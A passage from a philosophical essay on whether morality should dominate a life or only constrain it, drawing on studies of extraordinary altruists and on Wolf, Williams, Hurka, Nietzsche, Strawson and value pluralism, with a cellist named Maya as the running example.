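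The altruists also scored higher on honesty-humility, a trait that involves not seeking gain at other people's expense. Each extra point on that scale went with 84 per cent higher odds of being an altruist, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 236 per cent. The altruists were not consistently more or less outgoing, agreeable or conscientious. Rhoads and colleagues conclude that such people "are only less selfish".

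In two surveys of about 200 adults each, other Americans predicted that altruists would be better than average on nearly every trait, but they were right about only one of the six dimensions. Wolf's saint is unusually patient, hospitable and even-tempered, whereas real altruists seem to be no nicer than other people. This is a reason to doubt that we can work out what saints are like by imagining them.

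*Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* reports that altruists cared more than other people about preventing harm but no less about loyalty to their own group. This counts a little against the fear that devotion to strangers weakens closer attachments. But the study measured what people endorse on a questionnaire, and someone who endorses loyalty may still spend little time with their family.

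People who give a kidney to a stranger seem to do well afterwards. Pronk, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty Years of Unspecified Kidney Donation*, interviewed 106 of the 126 eligible people who had done so at a Rotterdam hospital, typically about six years earlier. They were generally satisfied, and one compared the experience to winning €100,000. The interviewer had coordinated their donations, which may have discouraged complaints, though several donors complained freely about the hospital. In Britain, researchers followed 373 kidney donors, 45 per cent of whom had given to strangers. According to King's College London's *Kidney donors who give to strangers do just as well*, those who gave to strangers had no worse life satisfaction or well-being, and no more regret, than those who gave to someone they knew.

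Some of the Dutch donors had come into conflict with their families over the decision. One man's wife moved out because he would not give in, and another donor broke off contact with disapproving parents for several weeks. Since hospitals screen donors psychologically, the results also leave out people whom doctors thought likely to cope badly.

This may tell us little about a dominated life, because donating a kidney is a large sacrifice that a person makes only once. In Cullity's terms, the act is deep but not at all broad. If Maya gave a kidney to a stranger, she could be playing the cello again within a few months, and nobody would have a claim on her evenings after that.

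### Are more moral people happier?

The best evidence on ordinary goodness comes from *Are moral people happier* (Sun, Wu and Goodwin, 2025), which used other people's judgments of a person's morals instead of the person's own. Friends and relatives rated American students in two samples of 221 and 286, and 711 Chinese employees rated their co-workers. The researchers also asked Americans to name the most moral, least moral and morally average people they knew, and 281 of those named took part. People with better moral reputations generally reported more happiness and meaning in life. This association largely held when the researchers controlled for religiosity and for how much the raters liked the person.

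The result is less uniform than this summary suggests. In Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*, Sun reports a link between morality and happiness in only one of the two student samples, though the link with meaning was more general. She also notes that the studies do not show whether morality leads to happiness or the reverse, since unhappy people may be too preoccupied with their own distress to think much about others.

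Happiness may also improve a person's reputation. In five experiments, Rose (2024) found that people judge happy individuals to be morally better. In *What is the moral person like*, Pringle, Sun and Carlson used two samples totalling 458 people to try to isolate the part of a person's moral character that the person and their acquaintances agree on. People who scored highly on it were more generous in an economic game and more respected, but according to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self view reputation and shared perceptions*, they did not necessarily have greater well-being.

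Even if the association is sound, what it shows depends on which traits the raters judged. Sun's team used traits that Americans regard as especially moral: compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability. Maya could have all of these and practise six hours a day. Most of them concern how she treats the people she deals with, so a person who keeps her promises and never cheats anyone will score well whether or not she gives away her savings. The study is therefore good evidence that people can respect moral constraints and be happy, but it provides almost no evidence about lives that morality dominates.

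The World Happiness Report's *Doing Good and Feeling Good*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment in which Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues gave people $5 or $20 and randomly assigned them to spend it on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier afterwards. Because the assignment was random, giving must have caused the difference. Across many such studies, the benefits to the giver are small to medium.

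But two qualifications in the same review matter more here. In one meta-analysis, the link between altruism and well-being was weaker when the sacrifice was large, even if the person made it for a romantic partner. And in a study of everyday helping, people felt better only when they had chosen to help. An open-ended duty to do the most good would require large sacrifices from Maya and give her no choice about making them, so the pleasure of buying a colleague lunch is poor evidence about how her fortieth gift would feel. Some people may escape this effect by fully endorsing what they have to do. Colby and Damon's exemplars often said they had no choice, yet they were cheerful.

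### Burnout and constant moral attention

Carbonell argues that Wolf's saint would defeat her own purpose. If Maya compared every hour with its most beneficial alternative, she would waste time comparing, and if she always chose that alternative, she would eventually burn out and help nobody. She would do more good if she sometimes played the cello for its own sake, because playing only to restore herself might not work. But she could still play only as much as she needed to stay useful, which is also the limit on the music that Wolf's utilitarian allows himself.

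Cher Weixia Chen and Paul Gorski (2015) interviewed American social justice and human rights activists who had burned out, and heard about a culture of martyrdom in which people felt guilty for looking after themselves. Because they chose people who had already burned out, their interviews cannot show how common burnout is.

Taher (2025) distinguished two ways of taking morality seriously, in samples of 149 and 118 people. People who considered being moral central to who they were tended to report greater well-being, while those who constantly noticed moral issues in everyday life tended to ruminate. The samples are small, and worriers may notice more of everything, but the contrast fits Raz's example of the coffee mug. Maya might be happier being someone who would never cheat than constantly asking herself whether she is cheating.

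### Do people want to be more moral?

Wolf argued that people have good reason not to aim at sainthood, and most seem to have little desire to. Sun and Goodwin asked 800 people which of their traits they wanted to change (described in Reynolds 2020). Participants were less interested in becoming more honest, fair or compassionate than in becoming, for example, less anxious or more productive. This held even after the researchers accounted for how honest or anxious participants already thought they were.

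People seem to give moral improvement low priority partly because they expect it to be worse for their well-being than other improvements, according to *What's in It for Me* (2025). Yet in a survey of 952 people reported in WashU's *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, many thought acting more morally would make them better off, and nearly half wanted to improve mainly for their own sake. Both findings can be true if people expect to gain something from being kinder but more from being less anxious.

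None of this helps Wolf much. Being uninterested in telling fewer lies is different from being glad not to be a saint. People's reluctance to become saints is weak evidence that sainthood would ruin their lives if they are equally unenthusiastic about modest improvements that nobody thinks would do so.

### Why people resent do-gooders

Wolf did not want saints for company, and some people react badly to conspicuous goodness. Marsh told Medical Xpress (2014) that some people think kidney donors are weird or even "crazy". Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025), in *Self Enhancement in Virtue Discounting*, discuss how people are often suspicious of good deeds done in public. In some economic games, the least generous players have paid to punish the most generous.

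Julia Minson and Benoît Monin (2012) looked for the cause by studying what meat eaters think of vegetarians. When asked to write down whatever words came to mind about vegetarians, 47 per cent wrote something negative. The more someone expected vegetarians to feel morally superior, the more negative the words were. In a second experiment, people who were asked to imagine how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians gave lower ratings than people who did the rating first.

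So people may dislike do-gooders because they expect reproach, and not because do-gooders are dull. Vegetarians are also a poor example for a critic of saints, because someone who refuses meat on principle is observing a constraint that otherwise leaves her free to do as she pleases. If meat eaters resent her anyway, that resentment cannot be a reliable sign that morality has taken over her life. Kidder admitted that being around Farmer often made people feel guilty about their own failings, but Carbonell points out that they kept seeking him out.

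### What happiness scores leave open

These studies bear on Wolf's claims about humour, personality and company, and on her suspicion that saints who feel their sacrifices must be afraid or full of self-hatred. They count against her on most of these points. But she never claimed that every saint would be miserable. Her Loving Saint is delighted with his life, so if many devoted altruists rated their lives highly, that would fit her account.

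Wolf's central claim was that such a life may lack things worth having, whether or not the person misses them. In an interview with Johnson (2021), *Are people who are moral happier*, Sun distinguished a meaningful life devoted to a cause from a happy one in the popular sense. Wolf would add that a happy and meaningful life could still be worse for having no music in it. Researchers could find out how much music, fiction or idle conversation exemplars' lives contain, which would be more relevant to her claim than another happiness score, but they could not learn from this how much of these things a good life needs.

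## Morality in theories of the good life and human excellence

Whether Maya's life would be worse with less music in it depends on what makes a life good for the person living it and on how a good life relates to a moral one. Nagel (1986) set out five possible relations between the two in "Living Right and Living Well", a chapter of *The View from Nowhere*.

- The good life determines what morality requires. Nagel took this to be roughly Aristotle's view.
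- Morality determines what a good life is, so nobody can live well without being good. This is roughly Plato's view.
- The two are independent, and people should put the good life first when they conflict, as Nietzsche thought.
- The two are independent, and people should put morality first, as utilitarians and most defenders of rights think.
- The two are independent, and neither always comes first.

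Nagel rejected attempts to derive morality from the good life, or the good life from morality. *The Good Life vs. The Moral Life* (2007), a blog post about his chapter on the subject, quotes his reason: "Moral requirements have their source in the claims of other persons". A starving man's claim on another person is no weaker if meeting it would spoil that person's life, so meeting it may not be good for them. But Nagel also thought that, beyond some threshold, it is unreasonable to expect people to sacrifice themselves and those close to them. He hoped, more than he believed, that people would always have stronger reasons to follow a morality adjusted in this way than to violate it.

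The blog post objects that this leaves Nagel with no answer to someone who asks why he should not pursue only his own good. Its own answer is that an immoral life would make that person miserable. This is a risky basis for morality, since it would give a contented swindler no reason to stop.

A moderate morality seldom conflicts with the good life, so on most days it hardly matters which takes priority. But if morality requires Maya to give everyone's welfare the same weight as her own, which is the kind of morality Nagel found most threatening, then which takes priority determines nearly everything she does.

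### Four accounts of well-being

Hedonists believe that a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. They have no objection to Wolf's Loving Saint, who enjoys giving more than most people enjoy music. The Rational Saint, who misses what he gives up, does worse. Hedonists also have to accept that moral constraints can make a life worse. If one of Maya's colleagues signs the false accounts, keeps her career and feels no guilt, that colleague may well have a better life than Maya, who refused.

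According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that a person gets what she wants, or would want if she were well informed. The Loving Saint then fares surprisingly badly, because he wants everyone to be happy and millions of people are not. A desire theorist could avoid this result by counting only desires about a person's own life, but would then have to say which desires those are. Mark Overvold pointed out in 1980 that without some such limit, it is hard to see how anyone can knowingly sacrifice herself. If Maya gives up the cello because she wants above all to help, she gets what she most wants, so according to the theory she has lost nothing overall.

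Other philosophers list things that are good for people whether or not they want them, such as enjoyment, friendship, knowledge and achievement. A dominated life may contain much achievement but little of some other items. But it is unclear whether a friendship or a skill would make Maya's life better if she did not care about it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare discuss this difficulty and Richard Kraut's response to it. Kraut thinks that a person lives well if she loves something, it is worth loving, and she is related to it in the right way. A cellist who plays well can meet all three conditions, as can someone who loves the people she feeds.

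Perfectionists ask how far a person has developed her human capacities. Paul Farmer developed several of his to an extraordinary degree, so perfectionism does not count against every life dominated by morality, although Maya's musical abilities would decline if she stopped playing. Perfectionists who think that people must become as excellent as they can leave as little room for leisure as Singer does, since Maya would have to justify even resting by its effect on her playing.

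None of these accounts implies that a life dominated by morality is always bad for the person who leads it. A critic who objects to such a life on grounds of well-being can therefore say only that it is bad for many people, or that it leaves out particular goods.

### Virtue as all or part of happiness

The Stoics would have denied that Maya loses anything that matters. They held that virtue is the only good and is enough for happiness. On their view, health, money and music are "preferred indifferents", which are usually reasonable to choose but do not make a life better. Socrates' similar view in Plato's *Gorgias* implies that a good man could be happy on the rack, as Bloomfield (2008) notes in *Morality and Self-Interest*, but Aristotle thought this was nonsense.

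Stoicism would make it easy to accept both moral constraints and a life dominated by morality, since Maya would lose nothing good through either. But if losing the cello does not make her life worse, then hunger does not make life worse for the people she might help. The Stoics still thought it right to feed the hungry, because food is to be preferred for others as well as for oneself, but they could not say that hunger deprived anyone of a good life.

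A Stoic life does not have to be spent at the food bank either. Cicero, drawing on the Stoic Panaetius, advised people to choose work that suits their own nature. Virtue would govern everything Maya did, but it might require her to play the cello honestly and well.

Bloomfield's distinction between two conceptions of morality helps explain this. On the social conception, morality concerns how to behave towards others, so a person alone on a desert island has no moral questions. The Socratic conception begins from the question "How ought I to live?", which she would still face on the island. In a dialogue by W. D. Falk, one speaker suggests that it might be proper to tell a woman tied to a demanding parent that she ought to consider herself and leave. On the Socratic conception, this could be moral advice. If "moral" means whatever belongs to living well, morality governs the whole of a life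 by definition, but that is no reason to fear that other people's needs will take over that life. Wolf and Williams were objecting to morality in a narrower sense.

For Aristotle, happiness is virtuous activity over a complete life, and it also needs friends, some wealth and some luck. His virtues include wit, which Wolf feared her saint would lack. Virtue shapes the other goods without replacing them, so Maya's place in the orchestra is part of a happy life if she won it fairly and uses it well. This is close to a life with moral constraints. But Aristotle also ranked the excellences. Van Ackeren (2014) points out in *Putting the Central Conflict to Rest?* that Aristotle thought the happiest life follows the theoretical virtues rather than the practical ones, so if anything should dominate a life, it is contemplation.

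John McDowell took from Aristotle the idea that virtue can silence other reasons instead of outweighing them. Suppose Maya could win a competition by loosening a rival's strings. A merely self-controlled person would feel the attraction of winning and resist it. A virtuous person, on McDowell's account, would see that the prize gives her no reason at all to do this, so she would not think she had given anything up.

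McDowell's idea that moral reasons can silence other reasons describes sabotage well. It is less convincing about the player who loses her career because she will not sign false accounts. She may be certain that she was right and still have lost something worth grieving for. McDowell did not apply the idea to every chance of doing good. Van Ackeren notes his concession that a weak moral reason does not necessarily silence or override a strong reason of another kind. Without that limit, the idea would be alarming, because Maya's reasons to play would be silenced whenever someone needed help, and she would not even be entitled to miss the cello.

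### Success in worthwhile pursuits

Raz (2004) argues in *The role of well-being* that well-being consists in the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. On this view, a successful fraud adds nothing to the life of the person who commits it, because its goal isn't valuable. The Rational Saint does badly because the Saint's pursuit isn't wholehearted, but someone who gladly and successfully runs a clinic for forty years does very well.

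Raz thought that moral actions also contribute to the well-being of those who do them. A sprinter who sets a record may not have enjoyed the race, and a donor may find it dull to write a cheque, but each has achieved something worthwhile. Still, in his view, doing right is not always best for the agent. In another of his examples, someone must choose between going to university and driving for a food convoy that will save many people from starvation. Driving would contribute to her well-being, but probably much less than an education would.

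According to van Ackeren, Raz therefore differs from Scheffler on what such a conflict involves. Scheffler allows that a moral act may contribute nothing to the agent's well-being. Raz thinks it always contributes something, so a conflict arises only when an alternative would contribute more. On his view, Maya's fortieth gift would make her life better in one respect, even though keeping the cello would have made it better still. She could accept this and regret losing the cello just as much.

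Van Ackeren mainly criticizes Raz's earlier argument in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz had argued that people take their goals from their society's existing practices, such as marriage or medicine, and that moral values come from the same practices, so well-being and morality have no built-in tendency to conflict. Van Ackeren objects that this works only if the society's practices are morally sound, and questions how many societies meet that condition. Even where they do, Raz has shown only that conflict is not conceptually necessary, and the conflicts people actually face still need explaining. Van Ackeren also finds two definitions of self-interest in the book that do not fit together. One identifies it with biological needs, and the other with a person's well-being minus the projects she values for other people's sake. Raz later gave up the distinction between self-interest and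 well-being.

Maya can make better use of another of Raz's claims, that people do not normally choose their goals for the sake of their own well-being. She plays because the music is worth playing, and her life goes better as a result. If someone told her to stop and she replied that her well-being would suffer, she would be misdescribing her reason for playing.

### Potential congruence

In an essay in Bloomfield's collection, Scheffler describes the relation between morality and the agent's own good as "potential congruence". Morality leaves room for personal projects and relationships. People who care about morality also shape their projects to fit it, so a musician who has grown up honest seldom comes to want a post she could get only by fraud. How often morality conflicts with the agent's good depends partly on social institutions, because decent people in an unjust society face greater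 demands and have fewer innocent ways to live.

The second of these processes cannot by itself show that a morality is good for people. If Maya had grown up believing that she must always do the most good, she might never have wanted a cello, and she would feel no conflict between her morality and her interests. Scheffler's account excludes this kind of harmony because it also requires morality to leave room for other things. He writes that a moral system which left no such room "would be no morality at all". This will not persuade Singer, who could concede the word "morality" and still ask whether Maya should let a child die to keep playing.

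Stephen Finlay, in the same volume, holds that what people morally ought to do is seldom what is good for them. His view of self-interest is ordinary, but his view of morality is exceptionally stringent, and he expects nearly everyone to find its requirements excessive. He and Scheffler therefore disagree more about how demanding morality is than about what a good life is.

An account of the good life might help to settle that. The New York Review of Books' *Morality and Happiness* opposes an "austere" view on which people may not test their moral convictions against any other purpose. It proposes that they ask which form of moral integrity best fits the life and personality they want. This test would favour constraints that Maya can live with, but slaveholders could also have said that abolition did not fit the lives they wanted. People therefore also need to consider what they owe others.

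### Meaning and the worth of what people love

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Wolf argued that a meaningful life differs from both a happy life and a moral one. On her view, a life has meaning when a person loves something worth loving and actively engages with it. Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone uphill forever, would not have a meaningful life even if they made him enjoy it, because the work accomplishes nothing. Someone who does valuable work but doesn't care about it would also lack meaning.

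This theory is more favorable to saints than *Moral Saints* was. If the Loving Saint cares about the people he tries to help and succeeds in helping them, his life is full of meaning. Concern for meaning counts against a life dominated by morality mainly when people give up what they love for work they cannot love, as Maya might if she became a corporate lawyer to donate her salary.

Wolf has also argued that things such as art and philosophy benefit us because they are good, rather than being good because they benefit us. One of her examples is practising the cello. A review of her collected essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that nearly all her examples are forms of excellence. A woman with a cognitive disability might never follow *Middlemarch* but take great delight in apples and walks in the park, and the reviewer hesitates to call her life less good. The objection also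 matters for Maya, because if only excellence could compete with moral purposes, a mediocre cellist would have a much weaker case for her free afternoons than a fine one.

Wolf uses one case to question a moral constraint by appealing to the meaning of a person's life. A woman hides her criminal son from the police, knowing that an innocent man will go to prison in his place. Wolf suggests that if the meaning of her life is bound up with her son, it may be reasonable for her not to treat impartial morality as decisive. Yet the woman is being asked only not to let an innocent man suffer for her son's crime, not to give her life to strangers. The meaning of her life explains why obeying would be so terrible for her, but it does not justify hiding her son to the man in prison, whose life may also have meaning.

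### Dividing a hundred units of effort

Moral goodness and other kinds of excellence may both make a life better. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the philosopher Thomas Hurka compared several models of how different goods combine within a life. In one model, a unit of each good always has the same worth. In another, each further unit of a good adds less as a person gets more of it relative to the others, which favours a well-rounded life. Other models favour specialists.

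To see the difference, suppose Maya divides 100 units of effort between moral excellence, *m*, and other kinds of excellence, *n*. The formulas below are illustrative, not Hurka's own, and each gives moral excellence three times the weight of the other kinds. The columns use different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Moral / other effort | Constant: 3*m* + *n* | Diminishing: 3√*m* + √*n* | Increasing: 3(*m*/100)² + (*n*/100)² |
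|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 300 | 30.0 | 3.00 |
| 90 / 10 | 280 | 31.6 | 2.44 |
| 64 / 36 | 228 | 30.0 | 1.36 |
| 50 / 50 | 200 | 28.3 | 1.00 |
| 0 / 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

With diminishing returns, a wholly moral life scores 30, while the best division, 90 units of effort for morality and 10 for music, scores about 31.6. Moving the first unit from morality to music lowers the moral score by about 0.15 and raises the musical score by 1. So Maya can consistently believe that moral excellence matters far more than musical excellence and deny that the most moral life is the best one. With constant or increasing returns, the wholly moral life scores highest.

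The example supports part-time altruism less than it may seem to. An even split scores lower than total devotion, and Maya would have to put more than 64 units into morality to outscore the saint. If moral excellence had ten times the weight instead of three, the best life would leave about one unit in a hundred for everything else. Wolf would still think that unit mattered, provided Maya spent it playing music for its own sake and not to refresh herself for moral work.

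The square root assumes that the first bit of effort spent on music brings an enormous return for its size, so total devotion to morality can never be best, whatever weight morality has. Real music may be quite different. Ten units of practice might leave Maya a clumsy amateur, while the last ten before mastery might matter most, in which case she would do better to specialise. Hurka distinguished this practical fact about how effort becomes achievement from the question of whether balance is itself valuable. A person could think balance valuable and also find that she has to sacrifice it to achieve anything.

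The formulas also treat the two kinds of excellence as competing and independent, although patience learned in music practice may make Maya a better volunteer. They assume that both can be measured on one scale. Chang's *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* examines how moral and prudential values could be weighed against each other at all. Finally, the formulas measure only the quality of Maya's life. She gains 1.6 points by keeping ten units for music, but that gain does not benefit a child whom those units would have saved. The calculation therefore bears on sainthood as an ideal, not on what she is permitted to do. Constraints hardly affect the result because they use almost none of the hundred units.

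In *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), Hurka limited the weight of a person's own moral goodness. He analysed virtue as loving what is good and hating what is bad, and argued that an attitude to a good is always worth less than the good itself. If a child's recovery is worth 100 units, someone's gladness at it might be worth 40 but could not be worth 100. It would be perverse to leave the child ill so that more people could feel compassion. Someone who cares more about being compassionate than about the child getting well also has the wrong priorities.

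Hurka's principle counts against Ross, who thought that no amount of pleasure could equal the value of virtue. But the principle compares each attitude only with its own object, so it does not show that music matters more than virtue. Gladness at a child's recovery may be worth more than a well-played sonata. A saint could accept all this and reasonably say that her concern had always been for the child, not for her own virtue.

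### Nietzsche's higher types

Nietzsche thought that morality might be to blame if human beings never attained the "highest power and splendor" possible for them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy*, Brian Leiter argues that this is Nietzsche's fundamental objection to the moralities he attacked. They present one set of norms as good for everyone, although different people need different things to flourish. Nietzsche illustrated the mistake with Cornaro, an Italian who recommended his own meagre diet as a recipe for long life. The diet suited Cornaro because his metabolism was slow, but many other people would have gone hungry on it.

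Unlike Leiter, Alexander Nehamas and Raymond Geuss think Nietzsche objects to morality because its demands are universal. Leiter replies that Nietzsche would not have objected to universality if people had been relevantly alike. Geuss and Richard Schacht also emphasise Nietzsche's claim that morality harms life. Leiter finds "life" too vague a standard unless it refers to the lives of the highest human beings.

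On Leiter's reading, much of Nietzsche's attack on morality is directed at its domination of people's lives. Suppose a young Beethoven came to believe that his ambition was shameful selfishness, that he should attend first to other people's suffering, and that comfort was the proper aim of life. He might never write the late quartets, even if nobody forbade him to. The damage would come from his ideals and motives. A morality that only limited his conduct could avoid this damage, because he could compose without deceiving or injuring anyone.

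But Nietzsche also suggested that deception and selfishness might have a higher value for life than honesty and altruism, and he rejected the moral equality of human beings. Comparing morality to a diet works poorly here. Cornaro can decide whether to eat less by considering his own body, but whether a great man may rob his neighbour depends on more than what is good for the great man. Philippa Foot took Nietzsche's criticisms of pity seriously, but she thought it far more dangerous that he denied that acts such as murder are wrong in themselves, whoever commits them.

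To justify the attack on moral constraints, a follower of Nietzsche would have to show that great achievement requires wronging others, not merely ignoring some of their needs, and that the achievement matters enough to justify those wrongs to the victims. Nietzsche, as Leiter interprets him, would struggle to show the latter because he is an anti-realist about value and does not think his own evaluations have any special authority. He hoped to free exceptional people from the false belief that morality is good for them, but someone who loses that belief may still have obligations to others, such as repaying a debt.

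### Gauguin's family

In "Moral Luck" (1976), Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who cares about his wife and children's claims on him but leaves them to live on a Pacific island, where he hopes to become a great artist. Williams argued that only success can justify this choice, and that the painter cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Failure would prove him wrong to have made the attempt if he turned out to have no gift, but not if an injury on the voyage ended his career.

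This justification need not satisfy the painter's family. Williams thought they might still have a legitimate complaint even if the paintings were masterpieces. He was arguing against the idea that moral value is both supreme and immune to luck, and he suggested that people who are glad to have the paintings do not in practice treat morality as supreme.

The claim on Singer's donor is unlimited, but the painter has only a few dependants, whom he chose to have, and a duty to support them would have limits. If he had left an office job against his relatives' wishes but kept sending money home, few people today would think he had done wrong. The original case, like that of the gangster who lives for his gang, counts against ordinary obligations as much as demanding ones.

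In his reply to Williams, Nagel doubted that success could provide a moral justification at all. If success determines how the painter feels about his life but does not let him justify himself to the people he left, that shows only that his deepest feelings need not be moral ones. To claim that he also did his family no wrong, one would have to explain how paintings they never enjoyed could justify leaving his children without support, which Williams did not try to do.

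### Admirable immorality

Michael Slote went further than Williams in *Goods and Virtues* (1983), arguing that some traits are admirable even though they are bound up with acting wrongly. His examples include a Gauguin whose passion for painting is so great that he deserts his family for it, and a father who misleads the police about where his criminal son is hiding. Slote thinks we admire a devotion that would not be what it is if it always gave way to morality, so the wrongdoing is not merely a separate fault in an admirable person.

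In "On Admirable Immorality" (1986), Marcia Baron replied that we can admire the passion without admiring the readiness to do wrong. We can test this by imagining a second Gauguin who paints just as well and as passionately, but sells some early canvases to feed his children. Nobody would admire him less for it. We therefore seem to have valued the first Gauguin's art and dedication, and his desertion was only dramatic evidence of that dedication.

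Slote could answer that the second Gauguin's passion must be weaker because something can stop it. But Railton's point about marriage, that a commitment can have limits without being weak, applies here too. For example, Maya might practise until her fingers bled and still refuse to steal a better cello.

Slote's position is more plausible if the object of the passion is a person. Some parents could not bring themselves to hand over a child to the police, and we might think less of a father who did it without a struggle. But we may want him only to struggle with the decision, not to lie. Slote does not say that the father's lie or the painter's desertion was permissible, since their immorality is part of his thesis. If he is right, moral theorists must give up the belief that every admirable trait is compatible with being good.

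## Value pluralism and whether morality comes first

Slote's examples are troubling because painting and a parent's love seem to matter in their own right, whether or not what people do for them is morally acceptable. Value pluralists accept this, so they have to explain why a ban on lying or stealing should ever stop anyone from pursuing such things.

Value pluralism does not by itself imply that there are many good ways to live. A pluralist could believe that music, friendship and knowledge are all basic values and still agree with Aristotle that the contemplative life is best. A hedonist recognises only one basic value, pleasure, but can accept that many kinds of life are good because people enjoy different things.

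Pluralism also leaves open whether people can compare different goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes values, such as liberty and equality, as incommensurable if they have no common measure. Options, such as training as a lawyer or as a philosopher, are incomparable if neither is at least as good as the other. Maya has no unit that measures both Bach and kindness, but she can be quite sure that saving a friend's life matters more than playing a gigue again.

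### Strawson's ideals and rules

The ideal lives Strawson had in mind include self-effacing service to others, personal honour, ascetic retreat, the exercise of power, refined luxury and closeness to nature. Nobody could live all of them, but a person can follow one and, without contradiction, want others to follow the rest. Strawson found it intolerable to suppose that the ideal life should have the same pattern for everyone.

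Strawson thought profound remarks about human life conflict in the same way. His example was the failed friendship between Bertrand Russell and the novelist D. H. Lawrence. Russell decided there was nothing in what Lawrence said, and Lawrence told Russell to go back to mathematics. Strawson thought a spectator could reasonably side with both, since ethics is a region "where there are truths but no truth". This claim is stronger than he needed. If Russell and Lawrence really contradicted each other, at most one of them was right, but two ideals can both be worth following even though no one can follow both.

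Strawson argued that almost any ideal depends on some form of society, and that no society can exist unless its members regularly keep some set of rules. Maya could not play in an orchestra if her colleagues attacked one another or never turned up. Strawson reserved the word "morality" for these rules, which he called the minimal interpretation. He saw morality in this sense as a "public convenience", vital as a condition of everything that matters but not something that matters in itself.

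Strawson considered this interpretation useful but inadequate. Suppose a ruling class enforces rules that give its slaves no protection. The slaves have to obey, but they hardly have a moral obligation to. He argued that a demand on someone counts as moral only if it belongs to a system that also makes demands on other people in her interest. Most people in the system must also genuinely acknowledge one another's claims. A clever hypocrite could pretend to do so and benefit from everyone else's honesty, but if everyone were pretending, there would be no moral system to exploit.

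Many moral rules apply only to people in a particular position, such as parents or soldiers. But Strawson thought some interests so basic that almost any moral system must protect them. Such a system will forbid people to injure one another, require some honesty and mutual aid, and include the abstract principle that nobody may insist on a claim while refusing to recognize the same kind of claim from others. In *Strawson's Account of Morality and its Implications for Central Themes*, De Mesel and Cuypers (2024) argue that this little-known account underlies his famous essay on moral responsibility, "Freedom and Resentment".

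These rules are close to the constraints and the bounded duty of aid that leave Maya free to play. An obligation can still keep someone from pursuing their ideal, and a person can still choose a life of service, because being moral may itself be the ideal that captures their imagination. Strawson thinks that someone who sympathises with many ideals will be most at home in a liberal society, where no single ideal determines the common morality. Such a person will also be the natural enemy, though perhaps a sympathetic one, of anyone who wants to turn one vision of life into everybody's duty. Comte, with his rule of living for others, seems to be someone who wants this.

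### A minimum that different lives share

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958) that some ultimate human ends conflict, so people may lose something of real value whichever they choose. He still believed in moral limits. In "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988), he wrote that societies could scarcely survive without a moral minimum, and that few people today would defend slavery, ritual murder or torture.

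The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire also thought that people agree more about evils than about goods. In *Innocence and Experience* (1989), he argued that people with very different ideals recognise murder, enslavement and starvation as great evils. The justice they can share is mainly procedural, and its basic rule is to hear the other side. Suppose Maya wants the town to build a concert hall, and her neighbours want it to restore a shrine. Hampshire would expect each side to get a fair hearing, even if they never agreed on whether music or worship matters more.

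These ideas suggest an argument from pluralism to a morality of constraints.

1. There are many good kinds of life, and no one can combine them all.
2. No single ranking places one of them above all the rest.
3. Whichever of them people choose, they need others not to kill, injure or deceive them, and they sometimes need help.
4. So morality should secure these conditions and not choose among the lives.

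The argument is most open to criticism at the step to its conclusion. John Gray objected to Berlin in the 1990s that if no value has general priority, then neither do liberty and peace. A warrior society might knowingly prefer glory to safety. Some constraints survive this objection, because even a warrior needs his comrades not to lie to him or kill him in his sleep. But he doesn't need the people he raids to be safe. Pluralism about values does not supply a principle that protects them, so the argument needs something like Strawson's principle of reciprocal claims, extended to people outside the group.

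The conclusion may also require more of Maya than it appears to. A child who dies of malaria at three never leads a good life of any kind. If morality should secure the conditions of a good life for everyone, Singer could accept this argument and still ask Maya to give up her savings. A defender of a bounded duty could answer that Maya also has a life to lead, so using up her life to secure those conditions for others would be self-defeating. This is a good reason not to take everything from her, but it doesn't determine how much she may keep.

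The argument is more effective against the claim that everyone should aspire to a life of service, since on this view service does not rank above every other good kind of life. But people can admire Maya for choosing the cello without believing that she has fulfilled all her duties.

### Why should constraints hold against art, knowledge and love?

Suppose an old man owns the only copy of a lost Bach cello suite and is about to burn it. Maya could save it by stealing it or, if he won't let go, by breaking his arm. If beauty is a basic value, and Wolf was right that no single ranking of values puts morality on top, why shouldn't she?

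One answer, from Strawson's minimal interpretation, is that rules against theft and assault do not compete with music as football does, because musicians depend on these rules as much as everyone else does. This explains why there must be such rules, but not why Maya must keep them today. Society would survive the theft of one manuscript from one house, and Strawson's hypocrite could agree that the rules are indispensable while secretly breaking them.

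A second answer is that constraints are claims people have against one another. Korsgaard, an American philosopher who draws on Kant, opposes the idea that morality is about producing good things. On this view, the person whose arm it is can object to what Maya is doing to him, and other people's gains do not compensate him, as Nozick argued about using people.

People's claims also restrict the pursuit of knowledge. Nagel (1977), in *The Fragmentation of Value*, noted that medical research and teaching serve future patients but compete with the interests of the patients who take part. Some patients must bear these burdens, but poverty and ignorance too often determine which ones do. If a researcher puts a poor patient through a risky procedure without asking her, the patient's complaint stands however important the discovery is. Similarly, in Wolf's case of the mother who hides her guilty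 son, the mother's love does not cancel the innocent man's claim.

This answer explains whom a person wrongs by breaking a constraint. It does not show that every claim is strong enough to prevail, since the old man has claims both not to be misled and not to be injured. The sick child abroad may have a claim too, so a theory of claims still needs an account of how far claims to receive help extend.

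Ross and many later philosophers would therefore treat constraints as strong reasons that other reasons can override. Suppose Maya could save the suite by telling the man that she only wants to admire the handwriting, then photographing every page. Many people would forgive her for that lie, but hardly anyone would if she broke his arm. Allowing exceptions is risky, though, because people overrate their own causes. Someone like Williams's Gauguin may sincerely believe that his next painting justifies whatever he does to finish it, and others could not rely on him if he alone decided when an exception applied. So the exceptions should be ones that people could recognise without sharing his opinion of his work.

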